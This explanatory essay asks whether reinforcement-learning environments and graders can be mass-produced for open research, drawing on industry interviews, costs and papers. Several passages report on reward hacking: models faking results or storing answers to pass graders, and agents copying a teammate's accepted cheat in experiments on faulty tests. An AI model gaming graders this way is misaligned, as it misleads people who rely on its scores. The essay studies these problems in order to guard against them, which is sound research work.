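# Can reinforcement-learning environments be produced at scale for open mathematics, cancer research and other hard, open-ended problems?

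## How tasks and graders train a language model, and why research problems are different

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a score, and changes so that the kinds of action that scored well become more likely. AI companies use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. To do this, they need many tasks for a model to attempt and many graders to score the attempts. They can produce both in bulk for competition mathematics and programming, but it is much less clear whether they can do so for research problems whose answers nobody knows, such as whether a conjecture is true or whether a proposed cancer drug would work.

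Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics and code. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say that text gave the model plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could then select.

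### The training loop

Each round of reinforcement learning runs through the same steps.

1. The training software picks a task and gives the model its instructions.
2. The model makes a number of separate attempts. They differ from one another because a language model chooses each token partly at random.
3. A grader scores every attempt, often simply 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. An algorithm changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more probable and the choices in low-scoring attempts less probable.

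A model can learn to solve problems through reinforcement learning without being shown how. When Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic problems, the graders checked only the final answer and the format of the response. The responses still grew longer during training, and the model began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. Learning this way takes many attempts. Each update to the model's weights used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and the run included 10,400 updates, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

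Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the startups that sell them training tasks. Terminology varies across the industry, but they use "environment" to mean the actions a model can take (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and the files or simulated software that determine what those actions do. A task is one instruction to carry out in an environment, together with its grader. The grader can be a program, a proof checker, a laboratory experiment, a person or another model. An attempt, which researchers usually call a "rollout", is one complete try at a task, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a task that succeed.

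One example starts with a repository, a folder that holds a program's source code and the history of its changes. The task uses a version of the repository that fails some of its automatic tests, and the model has to fix the bug. The environment supplies an operating system and the tools to read, edit and run the code. The grader runs the tests to check that the failing ones now pass and that the fix didn't break any others. Another example is a clone of Excel, in which the model might have to build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data. The grader compares the result with a reference solution. A single spreadsheet clone can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often has just one, because setting up another repository costs relatively little.

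Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a spreadsheet environment of this kind in *Spreadsheet-RL*. They collected questions that people had posted to an Excel help forum with a workbook attached, and had coding agents turn the replies into finished reference workbooks. During training, a small open model edits the starting workbook in a real copy of Excel. The grader then opens the edited file, makes Excel recalculate it, and compares the relevant cells with the same cells in the reference. On SpreadsheetBench, a public test of spreadsheet skills, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 12.0% to 23.4%. That gain includes the effect of better spreadsheet tools as well as the training.

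Graders like these give a verifiable reward, meaning a score from a definite check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In the older practice of training chatbots on human preferences, the score came from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people will like. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a checking function. Where no such function exists, developers can have another model grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. According to the overview *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, these graders take less effort to write than an executable check but are easier to fool, so a model may earn a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

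### What a group of attempts teaches

The scores still have to become changes in the weights. The usual recipe is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper substitute for an older algorithm. The older one needs an extra model, typically about as large as the one in training, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO gets its estimate from the attempts themselves. For attempt i, with score r_i, the algorithm computes a quantity called the advantage:

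A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the scores of the group, meaning all the attempts at the same task in that round. The update makes what the model wrote in an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Two other terms in the update formula keep each change small and keep the model close to a reference copy of itself.

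Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. Each success lies 0.75 above the mean and each failure 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

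If all eight attempts fail, every score is 0 and so is the mean, so all eight advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. (The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens if all eight succeed, because every score and the mean are then 1. The training system *DAPO* (2025) therefore discards tasks on which the attempts all fail or all succeed, and draws new ones until it has a full batch with mixed results.

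This is a serious problem for research, because a model is most likely to fail every attempt on the hardest tasks. A model with a 1% pass rate on a problem will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes *DAPO*'s filter for this reason, arguing that when every task gets the same number of attempts, training settles on problems of medium difficulty and may never reach the limit of what the model can do. It instead gives hard problems more attempts, which helps up to a point. With 64 attempts, the model with the 1% pass rate still fails every time in about 53% of cases, and if the pass rate is effectively zero, no practical number of attempts will be enough.

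Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, get around the obstacle differently. They show a copy of the model the correct answer, have it work out reasoning that leads to that answer, and train the model towards that reasoning. Their method kept improving models on logic puzzles where ordinary training did badly or failed altogether, but it requires problems whose correct answers are already known.

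### From competition mathematics to office work

Mathematics and code came first because their checks already existed. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its own method, and Guo and colleagues reported a rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same competition, starting from a base model (one that has not yet undergone reinforcement learning) and using no human demonstrations. By December 2025 *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) listed 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 coding tasks and 4,417 more general tasks in 1,827 environments built by an AI agent. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted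 more than 35 companies selling environments and described a move into healthcare and financial modelling, while Barber and Denain's interviewees named office work, such as expense reports and customer records, as a major area of growth. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports an acute scarcity of office tasks, because real office work is proprietary, and describes software that synthesizes them. In October 2026 Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorkFactory*, reported 112,686 synthesized professional tasks across 612 occupations, though they used these for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates a stronger model's attempts, rather than for reinforcement learning.

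### Five differences between research problems and well-scoped tasks

Guo and colleagues wrote that their success depended on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. They expected machines to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, and called the remaining tasks an open challenge. Research problems differ from well-scoped tasks in five ways, which cause difficulties in different parts of the training loop.

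The most obvious difference is that a research problem has no known answer, so the grader can't compare the model's answer with one that somebody has already worked out, as it normally would. It is also hard to tell whether an unsolved problem is difficult or impossible, because nobody has shown that it can be solved. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task on which the model never succeeds may be infeasible, unless another person has tried it blind and solved it.

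Checking an answer may also be expensive, even when everyone agrees on how to do it. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times and have the attempts graded for a trivial sum. If each of the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero had needed a $100 experiment, the grading alone would have cost about $530 million.

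Slow feedback is a separate problem from expensive feedback. Guo and colleagues made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because the evaluations took too long, even though a computer could run them unattended. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced its attempts in roughly 650 rounds of 8,192. If each round had waited a day for laboratory results, the run would have taken nearly two years, and many biology experiments take several days. The training software could work on other tasks while it waited, but the results would then describe attempts by an older version of the model.

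Research problems also take longer to attempt. The stronger model that Zeng and colleagues used for demonstrations needed about 57 turns and 136,000 tokens for an average office task, whereas a research project can run for months and contain hundreds of decisions. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as Shi and colleagues point out, so if a project is scored only at the end and fails, its good ideas become less probable along with the mistake that caused the failure. Scoring the intermediate steps would help. Kourabi and Patel suggest rubrics for this, but concede that it can be difficult to identify what a correct step looks like.

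Finally, competent people disagree about what counts as success. The disagreement is mild in programming, where many solutions pass the tests, as a researcher told Barber and Denain, and some are better engineered than others. It is deeper in science, where published results conflict even on basic questions, according to Kourabi and Patel. Two graders that rely on different papers could therefore give the same attempt opposite scores. Researchers can also accept every number in a result and still disagree about whether the result was worth obtaining.

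The table places four problems on these five scales. The times are rough orders of magnitude.

| Problem | Known answer? | Cheap check? | Wait for a score | Length of an attempt | Agreement on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet task | Yes, a reference workbook | Yes, a comparison of cells | Seconds to minutes | Minutes | High, once someone has chosen the cells to compare |
| Competition problem | Yes, usually a number | Yes, a comparison of answers | Under a second | Minutes | Almost complete |
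| Open conjecture | No | Yes for a formal proof, no for one in ordinary prose | Minutes for a formal proof, weeks or months for expert readers | Hours to years | High on whether a proof is correct, lower on the worth of partial progress |
| Cancer drug hypothesis | No | No | Days for cells in a dish, years for patients | Months to years | Often low |

The conjecture differs from the other examples because attempts at it can be graded even though nobody has the answer. A proof assistant (software such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language) can quickly determine whether a proposed proof is right. The grader needs only an exact formal statement of the conjecture and, since the conjecture may be false, of its negation. The difficulty in training on an open conjecture is the lack of successes. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero, however good the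 checker is. A company would have to find easier problems that lead up to the conjecture or give credit for partial progress, and mathematicians do not always agree on what counts as partial progress.

The drug hypothesis is harder in every respect. Suppose the hypothesis is that blocking a certain protein slows the growth of a certain tumour. Researchers can test this on cells in days, on mice in months and on patients in years, and a drug that does well in the early tests often fails in the later ones. Only the early tests could be run in large numbers during training, so the model would be rewarded for finding compounds that work in a dish. Even after a completed trial, researchers may disagree about whether the drug works if it shrinks tumours without lengthening lives.

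People disagree about how much this matters. Some expect companies to mass-produce research environments much as they did coding and office environments, with experts and AI models sharing the work of writing tasks. Others think writing tasks is the easy part, and that training can improve a model only as far as graders can reliably tell good research from bad. Still others doubt that research environments are needed, because they expect a model trained on enough ordinary checkable tasks to carry the skill over to research.

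## The case that research environments can be mass-produced

The argument for mass production starts from a precedent in pretraining. Until 2020, developers usually pretrained a language model on general text and then trained it further for each task. OpenAI's GPT-3, which was much larger than its predecessors, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and it often did better than models trained specifically for the task. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect the same change in reinforcement learning. They say that companies still train models on narrow tasks in a small number of environments, and that the resulting skills deteriorate quickly outside the situations the models have practised. They predict that training across thousands of varied environments would produce a model that adapts quickly to entirely new tasks, though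 researchers disagree about how far skills carry over in this way. The three run Mechanize, a startup that sells environments to AI companies, so they would profit if those companies accepted their argument.

### Ten thousand years of practice

Barnett and colleagues measure training data by how long the tasks would take a person. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break. They estimate that this training used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A company that spent as much on reinforcement learning as the leading ones were spending on pretraining would use about a thousand times more computing. If the number of attempts at each problem and the number of passes through the data stayed the same, it would also need a thousand times more task time, or 6,000 years.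 Nobody knows whether those numbers will stay the same, so Barnett and colleagues give only an order-of-magnitude estimate of 10,000 years. That is comparable to the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours. Filling that time would take about a billion five-minute problems, but only about 550,000 tasks of 160 hours, roughly a working month each. A company using the longer tasks, however, needs a way to grade a month of work. Mechanize's answer is replication training, in which a model rebuilds existing software.

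1. A developer chooses a program. The easiest to start with are small command-line tools, such as ones that encrypt files by some obscure method. Websites, professional software and games could follow.
2. The developer writes a detailed specification of what the program does and keeps the program itself as the reference.
3. The model reads the specification and writes its own version.
4. The grader compares the two programs' behaviour. The new version succeeds only if it behaves exactly like the original.

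The internet holds an enormous amount of software, and each program gives the right answer for any input a tester tries. A grader can therefore score a very long piece of work in the time it takes to run the tests. Barnett and colleagues think the tasks would teach models to follow instructions precisely, notice their own earlier mistakes and keep working when a solution only looks good enough.

They also acknowledge that writing tests that cover everything a program does takes a lot of engineering, and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of existing software. They doubt that replication training will automate all work, because even a very good coding model might be poor at management and at planning outside software, and they expect it to fall short of people's open-ended abilities. They describe it as a bridge to some later method. This is a large concession for research, because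 a researcher has to decide which question to ask and when to abandon it, while replication training gives the model an exact specification of what to build.

### What a billion dollars buys

In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, as Barber and Denain note. Early in 2026 several of their interviewees said one task cost between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but rarely did. Buyers also pay for the computing used in training, which Mechanize estimated at about $2,400 per task.

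| Price of one task | Tasks that $1 billion buys | Computing needed to train on them |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5,000,000 | $12 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | $120 million |

If the $1 billion also had to cover computing, it would pay for about 385,000 tasks at $200 each or 227,000 at $2,000 each. A tenfold rise in the price of a task cuts the number by only about 40%, so a company has good reason to pay for better ones. Barber and Denain similarly warn that cheap, poor tasks may waste the computing. The argument for paying more suits a company that sells tasks, and computing does not always cost $2,400 per task. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* records a talk by Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other experts to write tasks. Foody described a training run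 that used 1,800 professional tasks and about $500,000 of computing, or roughly $280 per task. The run raised an open model's score on corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%.

Environments add to the cost of training, but a company can spread that cost over many tasks. According to Barber and Denain, a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies, and that companies reuse them for later models. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence.

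Spending seems to have grown well past the reported billion. Speaking after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Foody said tasks cost $50 to $10,000 each and used $2,000 as the typical price for a complex one. Foody also said some leading AI companies might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, one such company would spend $1.2 billion a year with Mercor alone. The event's host said Mercor's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. Mercor has an interest in making the market look large, and some of its revenue comes from other services.

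Suppliers' revenue also leaves out the work that AI companies do themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Companies that build their own tasks avoid paying suppliers' margins and keep their training priorities secret. They also already employ the experts needed for tasks in AI research. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI was building its own team to produce human data and that xAI had taken a similar approach from the start.

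Money alone would probably not rule out Mechanize's ten thousand years. If an expert paid $150 an hour, the rate in one of Foody's examples, worked through each of the 550,000 month-long tasks once, each task would cost $24,000 and the whole set about $13 billion. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion, so the largest companies could conceivably afford it. Finding enough experts would be harder. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace they would need almost nine years to finish the tasks. The case for mass production therefore depends on software doing most of the work.

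### Making problems and answers together

Software can produce coding tasks in bulk. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started from 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in 30,000 public repositories. A language model worked out how to install each program. The pipeline then kept a pull request only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed after it, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, a little under 5% of the pull requests. Another project, SWE-smith, creates more tasks from each repository by inserting bugs into working code. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) rewrites existing tasks to be harder, easier or more varied, depending on what the model being trained can currently do, and keeps a new version only if it passes automatic checks.

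All of this is possible because the correct code already exists. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) instead uses programs to generate problems. It presents 400 environments, each with a question template, a problem generator, a checker and an adjustable difficulty level. The sorting environment gives the model a random list of numbers to sort without running any code, then checks the answer against the output of an ordinary sorting program. Higher levels use longer lists. Training starts at the easiest level. Once the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the hardest level so far, the software adds a harder one, and it eventually drops the easiest. This keeps giving the model problems that it can solve only some of the time.

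An environment can sometimes set and check problems that its own software could not solve. To make an integration problem, for example, the generator picks a function and differentiates it, and the model has to recover the original from the derivative. Differentiation is mechanical, but integration can be very hard. Zeng and colleagues think this asymmetry could eventually let developers train models on tasks too complex for people.

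They tested the environments on a model with 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 hours of reinforcement learning on Nvidia H100 chips. About 1,100 more hours in the 400 environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Another 3,600 hours on its old problems had raised the score by only 0.49 points. Adding environments helped even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems. Models trained in 256 environments did better on 50 unfamiliar ones than models trained in 16, 4 or 1.

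Nobody has solved these particular integrals and Sudoku grids before, so the model cannot remember the answers. They still aren't research problems, because the person who wrote the generator already understood problems of that kind and knew how to check them. Zeng and colleagues engineered all 400 environments by hand. They had tried to have leading models build them, but had trouble getting clear questions, reliable generators and checkers that could handle unexpected answers. The models were also often bad at finding problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. DeepSeek had more success with automation, using an AI agent to build environments for DeepSeek-V3.2.

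### Existing science as raw material

Scientists have also left behind plenty of finished work, in programs, papers and textbooks. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) turn scientific software into tasks by a method close to replication training. They run a workflow (a program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a simulator or a data-analysis pipeline) on several inputs. The model sees some of the inputs and their outputs, but never the code, and has to write a program that does the same thing. The grader runs this program on inputs the model has not seen and compares the results with the workflow's. In one task, the model sees a design for a six-toothed gear, and its program must also produce a correct eighteen-toothed one. Mechanize would give the model a full specification, whereas here it has to infer the rule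 from examples, which is closer to what scientists do with data.

The researchers made 3,000 tasks from 500 workflows, six from each. The grader needs special rules for each field, because two correct programs may round numbers differently or save results in different formats. People who reviewed 200 outputs without knowing the grader's verdicts found that it had accepted 2 of the 100 wrong ones and rejected 2 of the 100 right ones. Qwen3.8-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 22.8% of the tasks in a single attempt. Most of its failures were far from correct. Of the 2,781 programs that ran, 1,591 gave the same output for different hidden inputs.

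Li and colleagues trained a smaller model on the successful attempts, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, rose from 47.94% to 53.56%. Training on the same amount of data from each of four other collections left it at 49.44% or lower. They used supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment did not test how well the tasks would work in reinforcement learning. A pass rate of 22.8% is encouraging, though, because it would give a training algorithm both successes and failures to compare.

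The biological tasks were much harder for current models. Eight models tried a separate set of 100 tasks and had 44 successes between them. Only one of these was in the life and molecular sciences, and none was in the earth and space sciences. Li and colleagues caution that a program may match the workflow on every hidden input without capturing the underlying mechanism, and that their results concern command-line skill, not autonomous discovery. The tasks repackage solved problems, since any science they contain is already in the software. A model that perfectly rebuilt a program for predicting how tightly a drug binds to a protein would also reproduce the program's mistakes.

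Research also involves finding and combining what others have written. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, presents DR-Anything, a system that builds environments for this work. A model may search the web hundreds of times in one attempt, and search companies charge for each query and limit how quickly queries can be sent, so DR-Anything replaces the live web with a stored copy. It starts with a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as company names or user questions. An AI agent explores the collection from each seed, gathers facts, and writes a question and a grader. The system then predicts which searches a model would make while answering, fetches the relevant pages once, and saves them for training.

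In Chen and colleagues' comparison, replacing live web searches with a stored copy cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and waiting time for searches from 186 seconds per attempt to 0.8. A model trained on a stored copy might learn habits that fail on the real web, and earlier researchers had reported that this happens. The team therefore trained one version of a model with live searches and another in the simulation, then tested both on the live web. The version trained in simulation scored 38.2%, compared with 35.4% for the version trained on the live web and 27.5% for the untrained model. Their final model, with only 4 billion weights, averaged 49.3 on ten benchmarks, while the best earlier open research agent averaged 39.6.

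One of the three environments covers scientific literature. Its questions may be new and take real work to answer, but the agent that wrote them had already found the material for the answers in the documents. The simulation succeeds partly because web pages are text, and a copy of a text reads the same as the original. Nobody can copy a tumour that way, so an environment for cancer research needs either real experiments or a simulator that may be wrong.

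Textbooks and online forums contain a great deal of reasoning that no program can check, including proofs and long explanations. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) turns this material into multiple-choice questions, which a program can grade. GPT-5 removes several consecutive steps from a passage and writes wrong alternatives in the same style. The model being trained picks the text that belongs in the gap, and the grader checks whether it chose the original. One task uses a textbook's explanation of what happens when ammonia is added to a solution of copper sulphate. The equation for the reaction between ammonia and water is missing, and the model must pick it out from several false ones.

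Lu and colleagues made more than 700,000 tasks in this way from a mathematics forum, university textbooks and programming problems that had no tests. When a model had to write the missing steps itself, it tended to solve the whole problem from scratch, and it failed every attempt on over 83% of the mathematics tasks. When it chose from three options instead, most tasks were too easy because it could eliminate the wrong ones. With nine options, more than 70% of the tasks produced both successes and failures. Golden Goose is the purest case of repackaging, as every correct answer comes straight from the source text. Its tasks also train the model to recognize a good step, which is easier than thinking of one.

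### Running environments by the million

A company that has enough tasks must still run them. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, coding and agentic tasks (those in which a model uses tools over many steps), with attempts of up to a million tokens. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter article about the report, the model's developer, Moonshot AI, created 51.2 million sandboxes for training and evaluation. These are isolated virtual computers in which the model can run programs without affecting anything else. Moonshot started them from 1.5 million stored disk images, an average of about 34 sandboxes per image. Several sandboxes can serve the same task, so 51.2 million is not a count of different tasks.

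A sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model's next action. Moonshot's software therefore saves a waiting sandbox in 133 milliseconds and restarts it in 49, and the sandbox uses no processor time or memory while paused. The software can also duplicate a finished sandbox so that a grader can run tests without altering the original. Other companies have built similar systems. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes one that runs tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

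Moonshot also varied the tools, instructions and memory systems around the model so that it would not depend on one set-up. It designed its graders on the assumption that the model will try to cheat. When the task is to speed up programs on graphics chips, the graders reward fast, correct code but penalize stored answers and reduced numerical precision. A web-development task scores zero if the project does not build or if the model has faked the result.

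Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, half a point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it trailed the leading American companies' models by wide margins on two tests of research-level reasoning, according to codepointer. This is roughly what one would expect if environments mostly improve models at the kinds of work the environments contain. The evidence is weak, because the models differ in many other ways and the American companies also buy environments in bulk. Moonshot has shown that a company can operate environments on this scale, and that ability would matter just as much for research tasks if somebody could supply them.

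### The difficulty with knowledge-heavy science

Lu and colleagues doubt that problems generated from rules can do much for fields that depend on knowledge. They compared Golden Goose with the *RLVE* environments, using the same 1.5-billion-weight model and equal amounts of computing. RLVE was highly effective in mathematics, but it raised the science score by only 0.62 points, compared with 3.48 for Golden Goose and 0.13 for more training on the original data. The rules of calculus can generate endless integrals with known answers, but no comparable set of rules generates true statements about which proteins make a tumour grow. Lu and colleagues say it is unclear how to adapt the method to medicine or economics.

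These numbers support the objection only weakly, though it is plausible. The science score comes from a single test, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, so the two methods are about six questions apart. GPQA Diamond is also multiple-choice, like every task in Golden Goose, and practice with the format may explain part of the gain. But Golden Goose also improved results on the other tests, most of which were not multiple-choice, by 2.71 points in mathematics and 2.12 in coding.

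Supporters of mass production can accept the objection and use different source material. Golden Goose uses textbooks, DR-Anything uses papers, and software reconstruction uses programs that specialists wrote. The approach can also produce tasks for fields that had no public tasks of this kind. Lu and colleagues made 180,000 cybersecurity tasks, mostly from ordinary web pages, and just 100 rounds of training on them raised a model's average score on three security tests by 4.44 points.

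Foody has a different objection to automation, arguing that a model cannot reliably write the grading criteria for its own mistakes, and that if half the criteria are wrong, the scores are too noisy to train on. Foody concludes that people have to write the tasks at the limit of a model's ability, except in mathematics, some coding and some cybersecurity. Mercor makes its money by supplying those people, but the argument is serious, and the failed attempt to automate RLVE supports it. The best reply is that the automatic methods rarely rely on a model's judgment alone, and a grader with extra information can mark work it could not have done itself. In reconstruction, the original program provides the answer, and in Golden Goose, the textbook does. The agent that writes a question for DR-Anything has read documents that the model in training still has to find.

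All of these methods produce problems with known answers, but such problems may be enough. Students become researchers largely by working on problems that other people have solved, and a solved problem demands much of the same work as an open one if the answer stays hidden. A company could extend the idea from a missing step in a textbook to a whole project, giving the model the data and papers that were available before a discovery and scoring it on whether it reaches the same result. But a model may already have read about any well-known discovery during pretraining, so the company would have to use very recent or unpublished results. Laboratories produce far fewer of those than programmers produce bug fixes.

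## The case that grading sets the limit

Generating more problems is of little use if nobody can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (Patel, 2026), the chief executive of Anthropic put the chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the other half to doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR (the gene-editing technique) or writing a novel. He had no comparable doubt about programming, where tests can check the work, and expected AI to do it from end to end within one or two years.

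Amodei's doubt is small, but others think verification will determine how good AI becomes at research. Even if a company bought every research task experts can write, its model would still learn only to produce work that the graders score highly.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Many scientific hypotheses are harder to check than to invent. Anyone can propose that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet was good for them. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which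 depends on five properties:

- People agree on which solutions are good.
- A check takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The score can rank solutions as well as accept or reject them.

Wei treats being able to check solutions as equivalent to being able to create a reinforcement-learning environment, and does not list a known answer as a requirement. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve, which guesses and checks on a huge scale, can work on finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones. It doesn't need the best answer in advance, because a program can immediately measure any proposed arrangement. Known answers are useful mainly because they make checking easy, and people can often get the same benefit by writing good tests beforehand. Neither approach would make the diet easy to check.

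Wei's main evidence is that most popular benchmarks of the past decade were easy to check and that AI has solved them so far. But as Wei acknowledges, researchers adopt benchmarks partly because they are easy to check, so this record is weak evidence about work that is hard to check. The training loop gives the law better support, because fast scoring allows many updates and accurate scoring gives each update useful information.

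### Quality control

The companies that sell environments already find grading difficult on ordinary tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling was "the number one bottleneck". The founder said it wasn't that hard to find experts, but it was hard to manage them and check their work. A researcher at a newer AI company asked how a buyer could be sure that contractors weren't having language models write the tasks. Another founder said their company could earn more if it could make tasks of the required quality faster.

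Interviewees said resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A grader rarely works the first time, and one founder described "many many iterations" of testing. Poor environments are also a problem. One researcher complained of buggy copies of websites, hastily written with AI, that are useless for training.

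Suppliers can test a grader for office work by having a second expert do the task and checking whether the grader accepts the result. Graders for unsolved research problems, which are the most valuable tasks, are harder to check because no expert can yet supply a solution. Reviewers would have to judge the grader by reading its criteria, or by trying it on solved problems and hoping that it works equally well on unsolved ones.

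### When wrong work passes

A grader can reject correct work or accept wrong work. Both mistakes waste computing, but accepting wrong work also trains the model to produce more of it. This matters most on hard problems, because more of the attempts are wrong and the grader has more chances to accept one.

The grader that Li and colleagues built for reconstructed scientific software misjudged only 2% of the correct outputs and 2% of the incorrect ones in a sample of 200. Suppose a grader with these error rates scores 10,000 attempts at tasks of increasing difficulty.

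| Attempts that are right | Right attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,960 | 160 | 8% |
| 5% | 490 | 190 | 28% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

This grader is correct 98% of the time, but when fewer than 2% of attempts are right, it rewards more wrong attempts than right ones. GRPO makes the problem worse because it reinforces rare successes most strongly, so a single grading mistake on a hard problem has a large effect.

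The calculation is rough, because a sample of 200 can't measure error rates precisely and the rates may change with difficulty. Random grading mistakes would also do less harm than the table suggests, since they reinforce something different each time. Consistent mistakes are more harmful because the model can learn to repeat whatever caused them. The problem nearly disappears for formal proofs, since a proof assistant accepts almost no incorrect proofs.

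Wrong work that passes can also influence agents that are not in training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that contained a faulty test. In one experiment, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after seeing cheats that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected. One of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

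### Right answers from poor reasoning

A grader that checks only final answers may be entirely accurate and still reward bad reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer, and then measured two properties of the reasoning the models wrote before answering.

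The first property is whether the reasoning affects the answer. The researchers cut the reasoning short after k of its T tokens, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability p_k that it gave to its eventual answer. They compared this with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning:

causal importance = average over k of D(p_k, p_T)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. A result near zero means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it began to reason. The second property is whether the reasoning makes sense to a reader. The researchers deleted the answer from the text and had another model work it out twice, once with the original question and once without the question. If the two results matched, the researchers counted the reasoning as sufficient.

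Training raised accuracy overall, but on the main model, with 3 billion weights, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. When Yu and colleagues trained the model to answer without reasoning, it did about as well on the tasks where both measures had ended up low. The written reasoning seems to have added little to accuracy on those tasks.

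This hardly matters for a puzzle, where only the answer counts, but it matters more in research, where other scientists usually have to judge a new result by the argument for it. However, the experiment used models with at most 7 billion weights, and many of its puzzles turned out not to need written reasoning. Most research questions would be harder for a model to answer without it.

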